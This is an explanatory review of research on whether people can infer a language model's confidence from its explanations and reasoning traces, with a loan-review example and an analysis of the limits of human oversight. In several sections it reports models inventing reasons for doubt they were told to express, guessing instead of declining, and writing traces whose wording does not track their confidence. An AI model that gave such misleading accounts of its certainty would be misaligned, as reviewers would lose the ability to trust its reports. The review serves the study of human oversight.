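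The first experiments had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so even the little discrimination people showed may have come from noticing which questions looked hard.

### Longer explanations and hedged ones

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers. The explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (a median of 34) or only the answer and the phrase. The researchers used every style with every level of model confidence, so neither the phrase nor the length indicated whether the answer was right.

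The 179 participants gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it was unsure and higher ones when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase saying how sure the model was.

The models also made up reasons for the doubt they had been told to express. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, then concluded that they would be. A reader can't tell an invented reason like this from a real reason for low confidence.

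The researchers then estimated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings for "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary explanation | AUROC, matched wording | AUROC, model's confidence |
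|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Matched wording closed about two-thirds of the gap in discrimination for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2. People's calibration error also fell for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, it fell to 0.11, below the model's own error of 0.14.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. The AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried. But nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people might learn to pay more attention to one that did. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded hedges gave similar results.

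Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

This result is also weaker evidence about inference than it seems, because someone has to know the model's confidence to choose the right phrase, which then states that confidence in words. The experiment shows that people can read such a label, but a designer who has the number could display it instead. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reported Steyvers's view that developers can train models to write explanations that let users gauge uncertainty, but the study didn't train any models.

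Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why ordinary explanations sound more confident than the model is. First, developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Second, a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

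In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13, and felt about as sure of the answer (6.2 out of 7, against 6.0).

Participants then repeated the questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said it rose because they had received more information or seen the same answer several times.

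The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The last column averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy |
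|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

With no explanation or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people surer of their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without links, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

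People don't seem to have read the explanations very carefully. The explanations could be up to 180 words long, but those without links added only about 2 seconds to the average time per question when Theta was right and 10 seconds when it was wrong. People may have read for longer than this suggests, because those who saw an explanation spent less time writing follow-up questions.

The experiment can't show how well a model's text conveys its confidence. The researchers chose an answer and asked ChatGPT why it was correct, even when it was wrong. They report that the explanations resembled ChatGPT's normal responses, but the text could not have reflected ChatGPT's confidence in an answer it hadn't chosen.

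Of the 308 people given links to check, 189 never opened one. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a link (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). When Theta was wrong, they got 37% of questions right if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who checks.

### Contradictions as a free warning

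Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. In one of the three, the model wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half.

A contradiction is an easy cue to use because the officer can spot it from the text alone, without a confidence score or the right answer. If a paragraph describes an applicant as debt-free and later mentions a car loan, it needs checking, whatever the model recommends.

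People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. So the contradictions helped people doubt wrong answers, but most people missed or ignored them. The contradictions came from only three questions, though, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

The absence of a contradiction is much less informative. Of the 24 explanations, 21 were consistent, and nine of those (43%) supported a wrong answer. A reader who checked an explanation perfectly and found no contradiction could lower the estimated chance of an error only from 50% to 43%.

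A contradiction also shows that the text contains a mistake, not that the model gave its answer a low probability. Contradictions between separate answers to the same question come closer to measuring confidence in Yona and colleagues' sense, which is whether the model would repeat its answer. The officer could therefore ask the question several times, each in a new chat so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

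Asking a model the same question a few times is not enough to measure its confidence well. If a model recommends approval 60% of the time, an officer who has seen one approval and asks twice more will get two more approvals 36% of the time. The model would then seem certain when it was close to undecided. Each repeat also takes time. In the think-aloud study, one participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and needed three more rounds of questions to reach the right answer.

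### Can people predict the model's other answers?

An explanation might still help the officer understand the model if it shows how the model would treat a slightly different applicant. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this kind of counterfactual simulation with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car.

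| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence in the prediction (1–5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The paper concludes that explanations help people, but its results are much stronger evidence that explanations make people feel surer and find the task much easier.

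Participants' comments suggest why. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, but other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that question. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

The same study used language models as judges, and explanations seemed to help them far more than the human participants. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. Judges could decline to predict when they thought they had too little information, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often. The judges are also a poor substitute for people, because they made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared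 with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers.

Hong and Roth's June 2026 study used only model judges. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Gain (points) |
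|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |

A stiff sentence template was far more useful than fluent prose, and Hong and Roth conclude that an explanation's information matters more than how well it reads. Reasoning written before the answer helped the judge most, by 18 to 24 points. Justifications written afterwards may have done badly partly because the researchers picked the second question at random from the same passage, so a defence of the first answer often had little to do with the second question.

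Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used altered cases that were closer to the originals. They asked 18 language models to make predictions such as whether an employee would leave a company, then had five other models predict their answers about real cases that differed in at most two features. They measured the benefit of an explanation as the share of prediction errors it removed:

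gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of them.

Much of this benefit didn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. Explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. For the Qwen 3 models, their own explanations removed 34% of errors and the substitutes removed 31%. Models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage across all five model families. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

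Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same thing twice. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this by running two models many times. For one of them, even a perfect predictor could have removed only 78% of the errors, because the model's answers varied. The explanations removed 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes. But this variation is the uncertainty the officer wants to know about, and an explanation of one answer doesn't reveal that the model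 might give the other on the next run.

In a preliminary analysis, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations were more useful for prediction when the model stated higher confidence. If that holds for people, written explanations will help the officer least with the applications the model is least sure about.

### How often current models guess

A model can also convey low confidence by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures this as well as factual recall, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the test and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model guessed at among those it could not answer correctly. The firm published the latest rates in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

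| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

When the test began in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy and added others (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the older rates aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

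A model with high accuracy may still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but guessed at more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

The rates count only whether a model answered or declined, so they can't show how well phrases such as "probably" track its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured how people respond to such phrases, but they used much older models and specified the wording themselves.

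Even so, the differences affect how much an officer can infer from a plain, unhedged answer. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses at 59% of the other 40 and gets about 24 wrong, so 28% of all its answers are wrong. The other guesses at 4% and gets one or two wrong, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. Their explanations might read equally well, and an officer who had learned to trust the second model's answers would trust the first one's far too much.

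## Can people judge a model's certainty by reading its reasoning?

A model writes its reasoning trace before its final answer, so the trace might show doubt that a justification written afterwards leaves out. Suppose a model assessing a loan application writes "Wait, this income may be seasonal", recalculates, and then approves the loan. The loan officer could take the hesitation as a sign of low confidence, but the model might write such sentences about every applicant.

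### What a reader could look for

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases that are typical of different parts of a reasoning trace. "Hold on" marks a pause to rethink, "Let me check that again" marks a second look at earlier work, and "This approach is a dead end" marks an abandoned approach. A long trace may also be a sign that the problem was hard for the model.

These cues indicate confidence only if they become more common as confidence falls. The officer also needs to know how often the model usually hesitates, because ten hesitations may be a lot for one model and normal for another. A model that hesitates over the income figure, checks it against the payslips and finds it correct may even end up more confident than if it had never hesitated.

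Models also check easy answers at length. In one trace from Felder and colleagues' study, a model added the 48 clips a girl sold in April to the half as many she sold in May. About 65% of its steps verified or refined the answer, 72. A reader who took this checking as a sign of doubt would conclude that the model was unsure of a simple sum.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares the sentences before and after the point where a model settles on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of deliberation both before and after that point, so readers can't tell from these words whether the model has settled.

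The length of a reasoning trace is a weak indicator of a problem's difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. In *U-Space* (2026), trace length helped to separate right answers from wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlapped too much to tell from length alone whether a particular answer was right. Some models also generally write longer traces than others.

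### Does the wording match the model's confidence?

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how closely the wording of traces follows the model's internal confidence. A second language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared this rating with an estimate of the model's confidence in that step:

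faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a step sounds 0.5 decisive and the model's confidence is 0.9, its faithfulness is 0.6.

There is no agreed way to measure confidence in a single step, so the researchers used three measures. The first used the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The second combined such probabilities with the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates them. For the third, the researchers had the model rewrite a step ten times from the same starting point and counted how often the new version was consistent with the original.

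Average faithfulness was mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, which Gani and colleagues call moderate. But a model can score well on this measure even if its wording doesn't track its confidence. If every step's wording scored 0.7 for decisiveness while the model's confidence varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the average gap between the two would be 0.1, giving a faithfulness score of 0.9.

The correlations are more useful for telling confident traces from uncertain ones. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence based on rewriting. For single steps, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.16, and 0.21 with confidence based on hidden states. The word-probability correlations may be higher partly because word probabilities depend on how the model phrases a step as well as on what it claims. The rewriting measure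 is closest to Yona and colleagues' definition of confidence, although it tests whether the model would repeat a single step, not its final answer.

Training a model to reason can also change how hesitant it sounds without changing its confidence much. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces. The table shows the results for graduate-level questions, with length measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

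| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence (word probabilities) | Confidence (hidden states) | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 800 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 800 |
| Same model after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8,100 |

After training, both models' reasoning sounded far less sure, but three of the four confidence figures rose. An officer who switched from the ordinary Llama model to the trained one would probably think the new model was less confident, although it was slightly more confident by both measures. Someone who always used the same model could at least get used to its style.

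Asking the models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference on average. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, where the model writes a special marker in its trace when it is uncertain. The officer could spot the marker easily, but it sometimes appears before a right answer and is sometimes missing before a wrong one. It is also a form of stated confidence, like the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

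### How much can a program learn from the same text?

Traces do contain useful clues about whether an answer is right. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, wrote a program that counts hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify", then calculates

ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A reasoning trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and eleven checks scores 0.5. A high score suggests the model raised doubts without resolving them.

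Seven reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions. Four provided full traces, and the other three only summaries. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of hedges to checks | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Length | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.80 | 0.78 |

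The ratio was about as informative as the model's stated confidence. About a quarter of the answers had a trace or summary with no hedges, and these answers were right 96% of the time (1,330 of 1,384). The paper's figures imply that the rest were still right about three-quarters of the time, so a single "maybe" is weak evidence of a mistake.

These results are consistent with the weak correlations Gani and colleagues found, because hard questions could make a model hedge more and make more mistakes without changing its measured confidence much. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found more tentative words in wrong than in right reasoning when models classified classroom discussions.

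The program had an advantage over an officer because it counted every marker and used a separate list of hedges and checks for each model, based on 90 of that model's traces. The models differed greatly in how often they hedged. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries contained no hedges, compared with fewer than 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Other programs use information that someone reading the text can't see, such as how a model's internal uncertainty changes over a reasoning trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) shows that these changes strongly predict whether the model's answer to a maths or logic problem is right.

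### Do people notice hedging?

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read short messages, rather than reasoning traces, that an AI had written while placing puzzle pieces. They rated how confident the AI seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 85.5 for generic messages and 58.5 for hedged ones.

Hedged messages also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. With these messages, people rated right moves 27.7 points more likely to be correct than wrong moves, whereas with generic messages there was no difference. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the difference was only 8.8 points, although the AI seemed just as unsure. People noticed the hedges in both conditions, but hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong moves.

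A confident tone can also make people less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI's reasoning and its verdict. The researchers had put a mistake in most of the reasoning samples and asked each person whether the one they saw contained an error.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| No mistake | 15.5% |
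| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used hedges such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". These averages seem to include reasoning without mistakes, because the three flawed kinds alone average 58%. The confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report an error whether or not there was one, rather than making real errors harder to spot.

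The wording did not significantly affect how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI. But in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people lowered their estimates when a model wrote that it was "not sure" of its answer. Perhaps an explicit statement about the answer affects readers more than a "might" in the middle of an argument.

Missing steps are a particular problem for readers looking for signs of doubt, because there is no text to notice. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of it. People who missed a mistake in the reasoning trusted the AI almost as much as people who read reasoning without mistakes (3.12 against 3.23 out of 7).

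### Can people tell which steps mattered?

A reader who spots a doubt in the trace still has to work out whether it affected what came next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this skill with simple maths problems in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They removed one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the removed sentence had influenced it.

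Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence from a model's reasoning and four earlier sentences, and had to choose which of the four had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were missing. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

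People took a median of 44 seconds per question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. Technical background and familiarity with reasoning traces made no significant difference, but the choice of model did. People scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on traces from Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The paper's abstract says that these majority choices were right 42% of the time, but its results section gives 40%. With 25 questions, 42% is impossible, because ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%.

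One of the paper's examples shows why the test is so hard. A trace about a man who runs 60-metre sprints includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, seems the more obvious source. Removing the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

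The test therefore measures which sentence changes the next piece of text, which isn't always the one that supports the conclusion. A sentence can state a vital fact yet count as having no influence because the same fact appears elsewhere. Levy and colleagues also changed single sentences, not final answers, so the results don't show that people would fail to spot the step that decided a loan. They do show that a trace that reads like an argument can mislead people about how the model used it. If the officer reads "this income may be seasonal" and the next sentence moves on to credit history, the officer can't reliably tell whether the doubt made any difference.

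### Judging answers that people cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people decide which answers to accept. The study used maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but generally couldn't solve the problems.

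Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

The researchers measured "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

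false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
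| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people with the trace made more correct judgements than people with the answer alone. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. These figures don't fit the paper's description of traces as "persuasive but not informative", or its claim that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

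Still, people with the trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People shown arguments for and against were equally accurate, but accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Showing both arguments is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may for a large loan.

False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would be about 7% with the trace or with arguments on both sides, and about 9% with the answer alone. A low score doesn't prove good judgement, since someone who accepted one right answer and rejected everything else would have a false trust of zero.

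The groups were too small to rank the explanations, since each judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The 7-point difference between the trace and the two-sided arguments in how often people accepted wrong answers is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The rise in right answers accepted with the trace is about two standard errors, and probably less because answers from the same person aren't independent. Four of the eight problems each person judged were also the same for everyone, so a few unusual traces could have affected the results.

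### How a helpful trace can mislead

After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the full trace helped 56.5% of the time and the one-sided argument helped 83% of the time, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards.

| Opinion of the full trace | Answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
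| Helpful | 86.7% | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 35.6% | 66.7% |

The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about 45% of the time when people found the trace helpful and about 56% of the time when they didn't. A confusing trace was therefore a weak sign of error, but people treated it as a strong one. They accepted answers 51 percentage points less often when they didn't find the trace helpful, although the AI's error rate was only 11 points higher.

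Familiarity with the problem also mattered. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided arguments for these people, but false trust was slightly lower with the trace (43.9% versus 45.9%), and both differences are too small to favour either format.

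The two-sided arguments can't convey how confident DeepSeek R1 was, because a second model wrote them and argued both sides of every answer, including any that R1 was certain about. The officer would learn what could be wrong with a decision but would have to judge how serious each objection was. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, by contrast, showed evidence for a second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

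### The formats people prefer

Designers could also change how the reasoning looks. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers inserted a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of it. Participants had to locate the error or say there was none.

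| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The format with a plan was the most popular, but people found the error much less often with it than with plain steps. They thought the series of smaller problems was best for locating errors. They located errors almost as well with it as with plain steps, but it also led to the most false alarms.

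The false alarm rates are based on very few cases. They are consistent with 2 false alarms out of 26 for plain steps and 5 out of 24 for the smaller problems, a difference of three mistakes. The gap in finding errors between plain steps and the plan is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Some formats were also tested on different tasks, because the researchers could insert errors into the factual questions in only two formats.

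The reasoning averaged only about four steps, so these results may not apply to traces that run to thousands of words. Even with reasoning this short, people barely agreed on which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the participants had to estimate GPT-5's confidence, and an error in the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

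### How much work is it to read a trace?

Felder and colleagues cite a small reasoning model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read. An officer with many applications to review will not read that much for each one.

People also find raw traces hard work to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning about questions involving dates and events, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each group of 25 saw only one kind. DeepSeek R1 produced the raw traces, and another model wrote the summaries and explanations. A program produced the fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts, so its steps were known to be correct.

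| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably means, because the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number. The gap between raw traces and the rest is large either way. However, people only rated the reasoning and didn't have to use it, so the study can't show whether the easier kinds helped them understand the model. In the same study, training other models on the raw traces usually worked best, even though those traces were the least pleasant to read.

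### Tools that reorganise the trace

Felder and colleagues' tool, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide a model's reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution. It labels and summarises each phase, and readers can click through to the original text. One version shows the phases as nested boxes and another as a timeline.

Eighteen people used the boxes, the timeline and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. One of their tasks, finding the step at which the model became confident in its answer, comes close to judging the model's certainty. Eleven people succeeded with the plain text, 13 with the boxes and 8 with the timeline. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

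The task concerned the written trace rather than the model's measured confidence, and Felder and colleagues don't claim that a trace reflects the model's underlying computation. Four people using the visualisations chose a much earlier step, where the model had first solved the problem. One explained that the later steps were unnecessary. They may have been right about when the model settled on its answer, even if confident wording appeared only later.

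People found the tool less demanding than plain text. The median NASA-TLX workload score was 20.5 out of 100 with the plain text, 15 with the timeline and 12.5 with the boxes, and the difference between the plain text and the boxes was significant. Participants didn't finish significantly faster with the tool, perhaps because clicking through the phases took time. Most said that understanding the process made them more confident, but some became more doubtful when they saw how often the model had checked itself. All three problems were easy and the model's answers were easy to verify, so we can't tell from this study whether either reaction would help with a difficult case.

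In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) has the model write its reasoning in separate steps from the start. Each step states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it refers to, and if the reader corrects a mistake, the model continues from there. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text. Given Lim and colleagues' results, these ratings are weak evidence that people would catch more errors. The links between steps also come from the model's own account of which steps it used, and Levy and colleagues' experiments suggest that the sentences that look connected aren't always the ones that influence each other.

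### Summaries instead of raw traces

Users of many leading products never see the raw trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead. Judging by the ratings in Bhambri and colleagues' study, summaries take less effort to read, but they can leave out the doubts the officer is looking for. For example, a summary might replace "Wait, this income may be seasonal" with "Checked the applicant's income".

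Pandey and colleagues' results are consistent with this. About 35% of the summaries they studied contained no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces. The ratio of hedges to checks was also slightly less informative for summaries. However, the summaries and full traces came from different models, so the models' styles could explain both differences.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged 56.2% of answers correctly with a summary and 60.4% with the full trace. The gap is too small to show that summarising made their judgments worse. A lender could test this by giving loan officers the summary and the full trace of the same decisions and comparing their estimates of the model's confidence. Outsiders can't make that comparison if the provider releases only the summary.

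## What does this imply for human oversight of AI systems?

A lender that tells officers to read an explanation before they sign off on each decision is counting on them to catch the model's mistakes. This works only if officers have time to find useful warnings in the explanations, and find them often enough to catch errors. The argument has six steps, and some have much better support than others.

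| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The explanation contains a warning, such as a sign of low confidence | Findings: a complete bar chart does, a chart in percentages doesn't, and written explanations offer only weak signs |
| The officer can extract the warning | Findings, mostly indirect, because few experiments asked people to estimate a model's confidence |
| The officer has time to do so | An assumption about staffing |
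| The officer makes the effort | Findings from experiments with small rewards, and some interviews |
| The warning separates right decisions from wrong ones | An assumption until the lender measures it for its own model |
| The officer then decides better than the model | Often an assumption, and several experiments contradict it |

Low confidence can help an officer choose which decisions to check, but correcting them takes other information, such as a payslip. In the earlier example, a calibrated model gave 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, and 20 of its 25 mistakes were among the 60% answers. An officer who inferred the confidence perfectly and overruled every 60% answer would fix those 20 mistakes but reverse 30 right answers, raising the total from 25 errors to 35. When a calibrated model chooses between two answers, its choice is always at least as likely to be right as the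 alternative.

### How long review takes

A simulated reader needed roughly 10 seconds to follow a small decision tree. At that rate, predicting the model's answers for 1,000 simple decisions takes about 2.8 hours, not including the time to estimate its confidence or check the facts.

Checking facts takes much longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people researching whether single AI-written sentences were accurate checked about 25 an hour. Just reading a 5,000-word reasoning trace takes about 21 minutes at 238 words a minute, a typical adult speed.

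| Task | Time per case | Time for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at a simple explanation | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Check one sentence against online sources | 2.4 minutes | 40 hours |
| Read a 5,000-word trace | 21 minutes | 350 hours |

An officer working 40 hours a week would need almost nine weeks to read the 1,000 traces.

### How many errors get through

Officers can miss the model's errors, and they can also overrule it when it is right:

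errors after review = N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × f

N is the number of decisions, e is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors the officer catches, and f is the share of correct decisions the officer overrules.

Suppose an officer studies four in five charts properly, notices a problem in three-quarters of the wrong decisions among them, and acts on five in six of those problems. The officer then catches half of all the errors. If the officer also overrules 5% of right decisions, 1,000 decisions turn out like this:

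| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 125 | 38 | 163 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

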